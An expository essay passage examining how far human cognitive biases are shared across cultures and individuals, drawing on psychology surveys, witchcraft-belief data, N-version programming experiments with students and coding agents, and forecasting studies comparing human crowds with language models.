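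The Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller among large circles than among small ones, is a better test because it involves a mistake. Davidoff and colleagues found that Himba adults experienced the illusion less strongly than English people and so judged the sizes more accurately. Bremner and colleagues found no illusion in traditional Himba children until age nine or ten, while British children showed it clearly from seven or eight. Children who grew up in the nearest Namibian town differed from those in the villages, and the difference lasted into adulthood. These findings are good evidence that a person's surroundings can change the strength of a bias.

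But those cultures are very far apart. Scientific American reports that when the psychologist Michael Frank and his team compared Americans with Chinese people, they found no strong difference in how the two groups saw the Ebbinghaus illusion, though the Chinese participants were more likely to describe the background of pictures. Learning to read doesn't seem to affect how people see illusions either, according to a large study described in PsyPost's *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy*.

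Online surveys rarely reach remote villages, so they would miss differences like those between the Himba and the British, and may make humanity look more alike than it is. But few people now live as the traditional Himba do. If perception varies most between remote villages and everyone else, that variation would do little to stop most of the world's population from making the same mistake.

### How much of human variety lies between countries

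Economists have measured how preferences vary across countries more carefully than psychologists have measured how biases do. The Global Preferences Survey, which Armin Falk and colleagues published in 2018, covered 80,000 people in 76 countries and, unlike the online studies, used nationally representative samples. It measured patience, willingness to take risks, trust, generosity, readiness to return favours and readiness to punish unfairness. Differences between countries accounted for only about 7% of the variation in readiness to punish unfairness and about 14% of the variation in patience, with the other four in between.

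Values seem to differ by country somewhat more, but still not very much. Vas Taras, Piers Steel and Bradley Kirkman, in *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (2016), combined 558 studies of work-related values, such as individualism and deference to authority. About 80% of the variation was within countries.

Suppose a fraudulent message would fool 40% of the world's people, and 5% of the variation in who falls for it lies between countries. The total variance, *p*(1 − *p*), is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The variance between countries is 5% of that, or 0.012, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.11. The message would therefore fool between 29% and 51% of people in a typical country, and no country would be completely immune or completely fooled.

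If a message fools 40% of people and 5% of the variation in who is fooled lies between countries, two people from different countries would both be fooled 16% of the time (0.4²), and two people from the same country 17.2% of the time (0.4² + 0.012). The correlation between compatriots' failures equals the share of variation that lies between countries, 0.05, so replacing a compatriot with a foreigner barely reduces the chance that both people are fooled. If half the variation lay between countries, the same replacement would reduce that chance from 28% to 16%.

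So for traits like patience or present bias, the premise that cultural differences give little protection looks right. The same figures are evidence against the other part of the premise, that differences between individuals also give little protection. If 90% of the variation lies within countries, a single country already contains most of humanity's variety. Whether that variety protects anyone depends on how stable people's differences are, because some of the variation within countries is noise. People misread questions, click carelessly and answer differently on different days, and these accidents largely cancel out in a national average. If half of the variation within countries were noise, a between-country share of 13% would rise to about 23% of the real variation.

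### Religion and other exceptions

Some traits differ much more between countries. Gerard Saucier and colleagues (2015) gave items from nearly 50 psychological measures to 8,883 people, mostly students, in 33 countries. The countries differed most in religion, family roles and living arrangements, and attachment to one's own ethnic group or nation, and less in values, which cross-cultural psychologists study most.

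One likely reason is that people pass these things on deliberately. Parents teach children their religion, congregations repeat it every week and governments have often enforced it. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 let each German prince choose whether his territory would be Catholic or Lutheran, and subjects who disagreed could leave. Princes did not make rules about whether to prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. People also gain from sharing their neighbours' religion, since they marry, bury their dead and celebrate together, but they don't gain from being as patient as their neighbours.

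These exceptions matter more than their number suggests, because an exploit may depend on such beliefs. A forged prophecy might bring crowds into the streets in one country and only amuse people in another. A message that uses only a general weakness, such as impatience, would work everywhere. How much culture protects people depends on which kind of weakness an exploit uses, and experiments on choices between sums of money cannot establish how common each kind is.

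### Errors that many societies made

Societies with little or no contact have made similar errors. The Maya and the Babylonians both tried to read the future in the sky. People on every inhabited continent have blamed illness and bad harvests on witches, people believed to harm others by supernatural means. If separate societies keep making the same mistake, the likeliest explanation is something their members have in common. This evidence for shared biases covers a longer period and more societies than any survey.

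The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who lived among the Azande of central Africa in the 1920s, described how belief in witchcraft appeals to people who understand ordinary causes well. Old granaries sometimes collapsed on people sitting in their shade. The Azande knew that termites had eaten the supports, but they wanted to know why the granary fell just when those particular people were sitting under it, and their answer was witchcraft. A tendency to look for someone's intention behind a coincidence would lead people towards a belief in witches in almost any society.

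Belief in witchcraft is also the best measured of these errors. In *Witchcraft beliefs around the world* (2022), the economist Boris Gershman combined surveys of more than 140,000 people in 95 countries. Over 40% said some people can cast curses or spells that cause bad things to happen to someone. The belief was less common among educated and financially secure people, but it occurred in every kind of social group.

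Belief in curses, however, ranged from 9% in Sweden to 90% in Tunisia. In a population that was half Swedish and half Tunisian, the difference between the two countries would account for about two thirds of the variation in the belief. These are the two extremes, so the share for the whole world must be smaller, but the contrast with present bias, at 8%, is still large.

Beliefs about witchcraft also differed in content. European judges of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries hunted people who had supposedly made a pact with the Devil and flown to meetings at night. The Azande thought witchcraft was a substance in the body that could do harm without its owner's knowledge. Sons inherited it from their fathers and daughters from their mothers. Not every society feared witches. The historian Ronald Hutton found that the native peoples of much of Siberia blamed misfortune on spirits instead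 of their neighbours.

Societies also gave up their errors at very different times. Britain repealed its laws against witchcraft in the 1730s. The Swiss canton of Glarus executed Anna Göldi, often called the last witch of Europe, in 1782, and mobs in several countries still kill people they accuse of witchcraft. By the fourth century BC, Greek astronomers had good evidence that the Earth is round, but most Chinese scholars thought it was flat until Jesuit missionaries argued otherwise in the seventeenth century.

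The historical record supports a shared tendency to err much better than it supports a shared failure, in which every society makes the same mistake at once. Some of the similarity may not have arisen independently, because beliefs travel along trade routes, and people who spread across the world may have carried an early belief in witches with them. Even if every case were independent, separate societies that err in the same general way, but about different things and for different lengths of time, usually include some that are not making the mistake. Those that have given it up can teach the others, as the Jesuits did in China, if the two groups are in contact.

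## How much individuals differ in their biases

Countries differ little in most of the biases that researchers have compared, but the people within each country differ a great deal. Whether that variety protects anyone depends on how the biases are spread across people. If some people are easy to fool about everything, the rest will be consistently sceptical. If everyone is easy to fool about a few things, and those things vary from person to person, some people will resist any given trick but hardly anyone will resist them all.

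### The share of people who show a bias

Many of the experiments that made biases famous compared groups, so they cannot show which individuals were biased. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two ways of fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. Of those asked, 72% chose the certain option. A different group read the same options described as deaths (400 would certainly die, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would). Only 22% of that group chose the certain option, a difference psychologists call a framing effect.

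Nobody saw both versions, so the results give only a range for how many people the wording could have swayed. If the two groups were alike, between 50% and 72% of people would have chosen the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second. The upper limit is 72% because only that many chose the certain option in the first version. So even in this well-known case, at least 28% of people would not have shown the effect.

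To score individuals, researchers need questions that each person can get right or wrong. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, gave such questions to 1,279 people, mostly Hungarian students, and later to 527 English speakers. Besides framing, their tests covered three other classic biases:

- Anchoring is the pull of a number that someone has just seen on a later estimate.
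- Base-rate neglect means judging from a description and ignoring how common something is. A typical question describes a beer-drinking engineering student drawn at random from 996 women and 4 men, and asks how likely it is that the student is a man.
- The sunk cost fallacy is carrying on with something because of what it has already cost, such as watching a dull film in a hotel room to the end because it cost $6.95.

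Aczel and colleagues gave different people differently worded questions about the same bias. The table shows the share who answered wrongly, from the easiest wording to the hardest.

| | Hungarian sample, two wordings | English speakers, three wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 24–51% | not tested |
| Base-rate neglect | 59–64% | 41–61% |
| Framing | 50–60% | 23–47% |
| Sunk cost | 64–74% | 25–70% |

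On all of these questions, at least a quarter of people avoided the error. The exact shares mean little, though, because they depend so much on the wording. On a question about whether small samples are less trustworthy than large ones, 17% of English speakers answered correctly with one wording and 82% with another, and both wordings came from published research. Some of the right answers were also lucky guesses. Each question in the Hungarian study had four options, so people who guessed would have been right 25% of the time, and only 26% of people answered one sunk-cost question correctly. The framing figures probably also overstate how many people avoid the error, because people who see both versions often notice the link and answer consistently, whereas a newspaper reader usually sees only one.

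People who share a bias can have it to very different degrees. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, tested 157 French students. After seeing an anchor, the average student moved 13% of the way towards it, but individual scores ranged from 0 to 57%. On base-rate questions, some students erred every time and others never did. The students were overconfident by 7 percentage points on average, but individual scores ranged from 34 points overconfident to 22 points underconfident. The spread of scores suggests that about a quarter of the students were underconfident. Averaging the students' judgements would therefore reduce the group's overconfidence but not remove it.

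### Is anyone biased about everything?

People who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on mental arithmetic and puzzles, and psychologists attribute this pattern to a general factor of intelligence. Researchers look for a general factor of bias by giving the same people many bias tasks and correlating their scores. If proneness to bias were general, people whose estimates were swayed by an arbitrary number would also tend to keep spending on failing projects because of what they had already spent, and all the correlations would be clearly positive.

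Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov (2015), in *Individual differences in cognitive biases*, measured seven biases in 243 students. On average the students showed all seven, but every correlation between two biases was below 0.20. At a correlation of 0.20, one bias accounts for only 4% of the variation in the other. Berthet measured eight biases and found no correlation above 0.22, and several were negative. Factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores that could explain the correlations, yielded two factors that together accounted for 22% of the variation.

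Later studies have mostly disagreed about how to describe the weak correlations between bias tasks. Berthet, Autissier and de Gardelle (2022), in *Individual differences in decision-making*, found that two factors fitted ten tasks better than one. They interpreted one factor as a lack of knowledge, such as not knowing the rules of probability, and the other as misleading ideas that people have picked up. Erceg, Galić and Bubić (2022), in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, preferred a single factor but called it weak, and concluded that the tasks had "very little in common".

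The best evidence for a general factor comes from studies of a narrower set of tasks. In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) gave 331 people four reasoning tests. Two concerned base rates, one involved checking a logical rule, and one tested for the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Performance on some of these tests, but not all, reflected a common ability. Grimm and Richter (2024) gave 299 people four tests of this kind and also found a general factor, alongside more specific ones.

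Differences between the tasks could explain the disagreement. Puzzles with a provably right answer draw on the same knowledge of logic and probability, so people who lack it fail several of them. Anchoring and framing tasks don't require people to solve a problem, and susceptibility to one effect is a poor predictor of susceptibility to the other.

Even outside puzzles, some biases tend to occur in the same people. *Belief Bias Identification (2024)* classified each participant by the errors they made when updating their beliefs. Among those it classified as pessimistic, 52% also read too much into new evidence, compared with 17% of the rest. Many of the people vulnerable to an exploit that used both tendencies would therefore be in the pessimistic group.

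### Ten exploits

Weak correlations between biases suggest that different tricks mostly fool different people. Suppose that ten tricks each fool 40% of people, and that falling for one makes a person no more likely to fall for another. Then about 0.6% of people (0.6¹⁰) would avoid all ten. If the same 40% of people fell for every trick, 60% would avoid them all.

Real populations are somewhere in between. The correlation in the table below measures how strongly falling for one exploit predicts that the same person will fall for another, whereas the failure correlation compares two people in one situation. The calculation gives each person their own chance of falling for an exploit, and assumes that these chances follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for proportions, with an average of 40%.

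| Correlation between exploits | Fall for a given exploit | Escape all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 3.6% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 8.3% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |

At a correlation of 0.2, close to the highest that Teovanović and Berthet found, more than nine people in ten fall for at least one of the ten exploits. But a majority resists each exploit, so if the error is recoverable, most people can still correct those who were fooled. If all ten exploits were fatal and susceptibility to them were uncorrelated, only about 48 million of eight billion people would survive, which would be enough to continue the species.

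More people escape a series of exploits when each one is weaker. If each exploit worked on 10% of people, independently of the others, 35% would escape all of the first ten, and it would take 44 to bring the share who escape them all below 1%.

A survey of nearly 5,000 people in 27 countries provides a rough check on these assumptions. Ruggeri, Ashcroft-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *The persistence of cognitive biases in financial decisions across economic groups*, tested for ten biases and found rates from 28% to 70%. The biases were only weakly correlated. People showed 3.23 biases on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so most people had a few and hardly anyone had none. If the same people had shown bias every time, some would have had nearly all ten and others none, and the standard deviation would have been above 3.

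Careless answers could also produce this result, so it may be weaker support for scattered weaknesses than it looks. The questions offered two options, and people who picked at random would appear to have a scattering of unrelated biases. The researchers acknowledge that some answers may reflect random preferences, and responses to one item split about evenly.

Laboratory tasks also leave out much of what makes real exploits work. A swindler may need a victim who is lonely, in debt or unable to check a story, and such a person could be open to many different frauds. Susceptibility to different exploits could therefore be more strongly correlated than biases are.

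### What predicts resistance

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West reported in 2008 that students with higher cognitive ability were no less prone to many biases, including framing, anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. They were less prone to some others, such as belief bias, the tendency to accept a bad argument because its conclusion sounds true. Stanovich and West argued that ability helps only when people notice that their first answer might be wrong and know a rule that would correct it. People who read only one version of a framing question have no sign that its wording might be affecting their answer.

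Burgoyne and colleagues found a stronger link between intelligence and performance on their reasoning tests. After removing measurement error, they estimated the correlation between underlying reasoning performance and general intelligence at 0.54, so intelligence still accounted for under a third of the differences in reasoning.

Another predictor is the habit of checking a tempting answer. The Cognitive Reflection Test includes this question: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. High scorers are less likely to commit the conjunction fallacy or neglect base rates, according to work cited in *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*. Erceg and colleagues found that skill with numbers and a willingness to consider opposing evidence were the best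 predictors of their weak general factor. But Aczel and colleagues found no significant link between reflection and framing in any of their three English questionnaires.

Myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own opinions, seems to be unrelated to intelligence. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes an experiment in which people who thought good arguments are those that facts can prove were more prone to this bias. The review suggests that data analysts may therefore be more susceptible than the general public. The experiment did not test analysts, so this is a guess, but it is a reason not to assume that an educated population would be safe from propaganda for its own side.

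Wealth doesn't seem to predict resistance to bias either. Ruggeri and colleagues compared people who grew up poor and stayed poor with people who grew up poor and became comfortable, and found no significant difference in the rate of any bias.

Professional experience can leave a bias almost intact. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale showed in 1987 that a house's listing price swayed estate agents' valuations nearly as much as those of business students. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents denied it. Training designed to reduce bias works better. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) taught people about six biases with a computer game that gave them practice and feedback. Players' bias fell by roughly a third immediately and was still roughly a quarter lower two months later. The tests covered only the biases that the game taught, so they are weaker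 evidence that the training helps with others.

### How much of the variety is noise

The main objection to this evidence is that bias tasks may measure individuals badly. If a person's score on a task is mostly luck, it can correlate only weakly with their other scores, so biases would look unrelated even if a general weakness caused them.

Researchers check the reliability of bias scores in two ways. Internal consistency measures whether a person's answers to several questions about one bias agree, and retest reliability measures whether the person gets a similar score on another day. Both usually run from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). Berthet and de Gardelle (2023), in *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, reviewed 108 studies and found that only 14 reported internal consistency and only two reported retest reliability. Reported internal consistency was usually above the conventional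 standard of 0.70, although low figures may have gone unpublished. The retest figures were lower, at 0.45 and 0.58 for framing, 0.47 and 0.54 for overconfidence, 0.61 for sunk cost, 0.63 for anchoring and 0.78 for judging decisions by their outcomes.

*Twin-2K-500 (2025)*, a study of over 2,000 people, reports a retest accuracy of 82% across 17 tasks. Accuracy here means how close a person's two answers were, but strangers' answers can be close too. If 80% of people choose the same option in a two-way question, two strangers agree 68% of the time.

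Psychologists can correct for measurement noise by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A correlation of 0.20 between two biases with reliabilities of 0.70 becomes 0.20 / 0.70, or 0.29. With retest reliabilities of 0.50, it becomes 0.40. By the calculation above, 20% of people would then escape all ten exploits instead of 8%, but the other 80% would still fall for at least one.

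Correcting a correlation for unreliability works only if the measures are reasonably reliable to begin with. In Berthet's first study, the reliability of framing scores was 0.15 and that of overconfidence scores was 0.36. Correcting their observed correlation of 0.17 gives 0.73, which would suggest a strong general tendency toward bias. Berthet then wrote better questions and tested 104 other people. The reliabilities rose to 0.74 and 0.81, but the correlation fell to 0.06, or 0.08 after correction. If noise had been hiding a strong link, the better measures should have revealed it. A sample of 104 could still miss a modest correlation, perhaps as high as 0.3, so these results are stronger evidence against a strong general factor for these biases than against a weak one.

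Low reliability can also mean that people hardly differ, as the monoculture argument would predict, because a scale cannot rank people consistently if they all have a bias to the same degree. Berthet found a large average effect for the sunk cost fallacy, with reliabilities of only 0.35 and 0.08, but the scores may reflect confusion about the questions more than a bias that everyone shares. Students rated their choices from 1 (correct) to 6 (fully biased) and averaged 3.7 and 3.6, close to the 3.5 expected from random answers.

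Noise in people's responses protects some of them from a single attempt at fraud but leaves them exposed to repeated attempts. Suppose 40% of people fall for a fraudulent message on any given day. The result that day is the same whether the other 60% are immune or merely lucky. If they are immune, nine more messages will catch nobody new. If everyone has a 40% chance of falling for it each time, only 0.6% will escape all ten. With a correlation of 0.5 between one day and another, roughly what the retest figures suggest, the beta calculation gives 26% escaping. People also learn to recognise a message they have seen before, which would raise that figure, but a swindler can change the wording.

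## Whether independent people make the same mistakes

People with different biases may still fail in the same situations, if some situations are hard for nearly everyone. To measure how often this happens, a researcher has to give many people the same tasks, keep them from talking to one another and record who fails at each. Software engineers have done this on a larger scale than psychologists can, because they can run each person's finished program on a million test cases.

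### Twenty-seven programmers

The computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program receives points from a radar, checks 15 conditions (such as whether three of the points fit inside a circle of a given size) and uses the results to determine whether to launch an interceptor.

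Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and on average a program failed on 702 of the million inputs, or 0.07%. Given each program's failure rate, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times if their failures had been independent, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog The Shape of Code. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

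This result rules out independence, but it also shows far less shared error than a monoculture would. The published counts imply about 4,550 joint failures, counting each pair of programs that failed on the same input once. That is about 36 times as many as independence predicts, but the correlation between failures was only 0.018. When one program failed, the chance that any given other program would fail on the same input rose from 0.07% to 1.8%. By the formula for the effective number of minds, the 27 programs were equivalent to about 18 independent ones. No more than eight ever failed together, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right on all one million inputs.

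### Why the students failed together

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. One condition requires the program to work out whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is zero or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of these two cases. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on all 37 inputs where the second failed.

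People can also make the same mistake but mostly fail in different cases. Four students wrote programs that compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

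Some programs also failed on the same inputs because of apparently different errors. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced this to special cases that cause trouble at several points in the solution.

Knight and Leveson suggested another reason why so many of the remaining faults were common ones. Students tested their programs before submitting them and had a good chance of noticing unusual slips. A mistake that comes from a common misconception is harder to catch, because whoever writes the tests may share it. Timothy Shimeall and Leveson later studied eight versions of another program and found that even extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind correlated failures.

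Something similar may happen when people correct one another. Friends can point out an error that only one of them makes, but they have no reason to mention one that they all make. Conversation would then remove individual biases faster than shared ones, and the errors left in a society would be more alike than those its members started with.

### Objections and repetitions

Most of the criticism of the experiment came from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of combining separately written programs, and his former students. They objected that the programmers were students working on a small problem, that the testing was inadequate, and that a more disciplined method would have prevented most of the faults. Knight and Leveson pointed out in reply that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments with reported failure rates. One participant with more than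 ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student with none. All the correlated failures involved programs from both universities, which are 3,000 miles apart.

A group led by David Eckhardt of NASA then repeated the test with 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to the one the critics preferred. The group included one of the critics, John Kelly. The programs failed on 0.6% of inputs on average, and the group also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently. According to Knight and Leveson, the other experiments that the critics cited had never tested for independence.

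Training and procedure seem to affect how often people make the same mistakes. According to *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026), later work by Cai and colleagues showed that better-trained programmers and more stable specifications can drastically reduce the number of coincident failures. People's tendency to fail together is therefore not fixed, even on a single kind of task.

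The objection about the shared specification is still open. All the students worked from the same document, so an unclear sentence could have misled many of them at once. Knight and Leveson had corrected the document after an earlier experiment and believed that none of the shared faults came from ambiguity in it, but The Shape of Code reports no known published study of how much a common specification contributes to such faults. This matters more to engineers, who can write several specifications, than to the question of whether humanity is a monoculture, because many people also read the same rumour, and an ambiguity that misleads them all is part of the danger.

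### The same task for coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write, run and correct code. They gave the 1986 specification to five such systems, which between them used 23 language models, and asked for a version in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, the researchers observed 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently.

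The agents' programs failed together far more strongly than the students' programs, although their excess over independence was smaller, at 3.7 times compared with 9.9 times. The smaller excess does not mean that the agents were more diverse. In the table, the correlations, the effective numbers and the students' vote of three are calculations from the published counts.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
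|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures in a million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed (expected) | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed (observed) | 1,255 | 429 |
| Observed divided by expected | 9.9 | 3.7 |
| Failure correlation | 0.018 | about 0.15 |
| Effective number of minds | 18 | about 6 |
| Average failures of a majority vote of three | 37 | 131 |

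The ratio is misleading because it counts an input once, whether two programs fail on it or twenty. The students' joint failures usually involved two, three or four programs. The agents' figures fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs failed on almost exactly the same 419 inputs. In each of the three languages, 419 inputs caused two or more programs to fail. If 18 programs shared those failures, 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups of three would contain at least two of the 18, and the average group would fail 5,406 / 17,296 × 419 = 131 times, which is the average that Ron and colleagues report.

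The expected number also depends heavily on one bad program in each experiment. That program, with around 10,000 failures, accounts for more than 70% of the joint failures that independence predicts, so one better or worse programmer would have changed the ratio a great deal. Within a single language, the agents' excess ranged from 17 times in Python to 155 times in Pascal, although the observed number was 419 in both. The experiments also used different reference programs and generated their random inputs separately, and the language models had learned from much of the same text.

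Most of the agents' failures came from a geometrical mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, thin triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. Ron and colleagues describe the failures as concentrated in hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. This mistake seems to come from difficulty rather than ambiguity, since the specification states that the test is only whether the points fit.

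Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a vote of three, and 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. But voting helped the students much more, cutting their average from 702 to 37. If their failures had been independent, a vote of three would have failed only about once in a million inputs.

People's mistakes are not always as varied as those of the 1986 students. In Phyllis Nagel and James Skrivan's earlier human study of the same specification, one coding mistake caused around 80% of the wrong outputs and another caused 16%, according to The Shape of Code.

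### Thousands of programmers and one trap

Almeida and colleagues studied a far larger human population, taken from a website where people submit solutions to programming puzzles. One puzzle gives the program two whole numbers. For every number between them, the program must repeat a rule (halve an even number, triple an odd one and add one) until it reaches 1, and then report the longest of these sequences. The researchers removed programs that never gave a right answer and kept at most one per author in each programming language, which left 15,295 human solutions to test on 5,000 pairs of numbers.

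About 43% of the human programs failed on each of 3,725 of these pairs. The first number ranged from 1 to 100 and the second from 1 to 50, and the first is larger in exactly 3,725 of the 5,000 possible pairs. So the common mistake was almost certainly to assume that the smaller number would come first. Thousands of people who had never met made this same unstated assumption. If hardly anyone failed on the other pairs, the failure correlation was about 0.16, and the whole population would be equivalent to only about six independent minds.

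The commercial AI models failed on those pairs only about 2.5% of the time. On another puzzle, the models did worse than human programmers. Of its 99 tests, four were hard for the human programmers, meaning that more than 20% of their programs failed, and 98 were hard for the commercial models, perhaps because they got the required output format wrong. Because people and models tended to fail on different tests, pairs of one human and one AI program usually failed together least often. In some groups they failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent, an instance of Littlewood and Miller's negative covariance.

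Differences between human programmers helped less. Pairing a C program with one in C++, a closely related language, gave little more protection than pairing two programs in the same language, but pairing C++ with Java or Pascal gave more. Almeida and colleagues warn against relying on their figures for the most reliable programs, because those groups contain so few faulty programs that a single kind of mistake can dominate.

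### Questions that most people get wrong

Most people were usually right on these programming tasks, so a majority vote of a large group would have removed nearly all the errors. However, some questions mislead most people who answer them, and a majority vote cannot correct those errors.

Joseph Simmons and colleagues (2011) found such a question in sports betting, where a bet on the favourite wins only if that team wins by more than the bookmaker's point spread. In a season-long experiment, American football fans bet more than $20,000 on games whose spreads put the favourites at a disadvantage, so that betting on the underdog was usually wiser. The fans kept backing the favourites, even when they knew about the disadvantage, and the bias grew as the season went on.

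But when the researchers asked fans to estimate how many points a team would win by, the crowd's estimates were unbiased, so the crowd already had the knowledge it needed. Choosing a side had prompted people to think about which team was better, while estimating points made them think about the margin. A shared bias can therefore depend on how a question is framed, which gives an advantage to whoever chooses the wording.

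Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found shared errors in simpler questions about everyday life. In one, soup is on a table, someone turns on the stove, and the respondent must say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People often say warmer, though the soup is not on the stove. The 142 participants answered 71% of the questions correctly on average, but were systematically wrong on some. Inattention does not explain these errors, because when another group of 70 people got a second look at questions they had got wrong, they tended to repeat their mistakes, and some justified them.

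A group can't reliably avoid mistakes by listening to its most confident members. The psychologist Asher Koriat (2012) paired people for analysis only and took the more confident partner's answer to each question. These answers were more accurate than the better partner's on questions that most people get right, but less accurate on questions that most people get wrong. Koriat concluded that confidence tracks how widely others share an answer rather than whether it is true. If most of the considerations that come to mind favour one answer, people choose it and feel sure of it, even when those considerations are misleading.

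### Recovering the informed minority

Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017) proposed a way to find the right answer when most people are wrong. They asked people to answer a question and predict how many others would give each answer. Their method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% say yes. The capital is Harrisburg. If it really were Philadelphia, nobody would have learned otherwise, and perhaps 90% would say yes. People are unsure which case is true, so each person predicts a "yes" share between 65% and 90%, and the average prediction is higher than the actual 65%. "No" is more popular than people predicted, so the method picks "no".

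The reasoning also works in the other direction. Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, and more people say so than would if it were not. People's predictions of the "yes" share fall between the actual share and the lower share there would be if Columbia were not the capital, so "yes" is more popular than predicted and the method picks it. The proof assumes that people have a reasonable idea of how the votes would divide in either case, which is a strong assumption for unfamiliar questions. It holds even if most people are wrong or the informed ones are not confident.

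Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, doctors' judgements of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made about 21% fewer errors than a simple majority vote, which is a useful gain but leaves most of the errors in place.

The method works only if some people know the answer and someone collects everybody's votes and their predictions of how others will vote. A swindler's victim usually decides alone, so the method would rarely help. It would also fail if everyone in a population gave the same answer and expected everyone else to give it too, as fresh copies of one person might, because no answer would be surprisingly popular.

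### Errors among forecasters

Errors in forecasts and estimates have a size as well as a direction, so researchers can measure how much of each person's error the others share. The oldest well-known case is a competition at a livestock fair in Plymouth, England, to guess what an ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. Francis Galton analysed 787 of the guesses in 1907. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds, 9 pounds above the true weight of 1,198. Half of the guesses fell between 1,162 and 1,236 pounds, so a typical individual error was roughly 55 pounds.

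Averaging over a large crowd cancels all but the shared errors, so the correlation between people's errors is roughly the squared error of the average divided by the average squared error of the individuals. For the ox, this is about 9² / 55², or 3%. One ox is not enough to estimate a correlation, and many of the ticket buyers may have been butchers and farmers. But if other questions gave the same figure, the average of a large crowd would be as accurate as the average of more than 30 people whose errors were independent.

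Spiro's three language models are at the other extreme, with an average error correlation of 0.77. Correlations were 0.82 for the closest pair and about 0.74 for each of the other two pairs. The correlation hardly changed when Spiro removed the 27% of questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. At 0.77, the three models count as 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that above 1.3.

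Spiro attributes the human range of 0.1 to 0.3 to a 2014 paper by Albert Mannes and colleagues, but doesn't say which forecasters or what measure of error it describes. At those values, three people would count as 1.9 to 2.5 independent forecasters, and a very large crowd would count as 3.3 to 10.

Spiro's data suggest that the human range should not be compared with the models' figure. The questions came from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and each had at least 20 human forecasters. Spiro scored forecasts by their average squared error, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The human crowd scored 0.084 and the best model 0.161.

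If the human forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.3, averaging 20 forecasts would remove about two thirds of a typical forecaster's squared error. For the crowd to score 0.084, the typical forecaster would then have to score about 0.25, no better than someone who always answers 50%. With a correlation of 0.1, the typical forecaster's score would have to be far worse. Neither score is plausible for people whom Spiro describes as experienced and well calibrated.

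If the typical forecaster instead scored 0.13, the correlation would be about 0.65, and the effective number of minds would be at most about 1.5. This estimate is rough, because the 0.13 is a guess and Metaculus combines forecasts by taking a median that gives more weight to recent ones. But a correlation of 0.65 puts people much closer to the models than one of 0.1 to 0.3 does.

As with the models, much of this correlation comes from the questions and not from how people think, because when an unlikely event happens, every good forecaster has a large error. To measure how much comes from similar thinking, researchers would have to compare the forecasts with the best forecast anyone could have made at the time, which nobody knows.

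Spiro also compared the topics on which human forecasters and models were too high or too low. For questions that closed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the two patterns matched closely, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training text. For questions that closed after the release, however, the correlation was −0.28, based on 60 questions. The comparison covered only five topics, so either figure could easily be due to chance.

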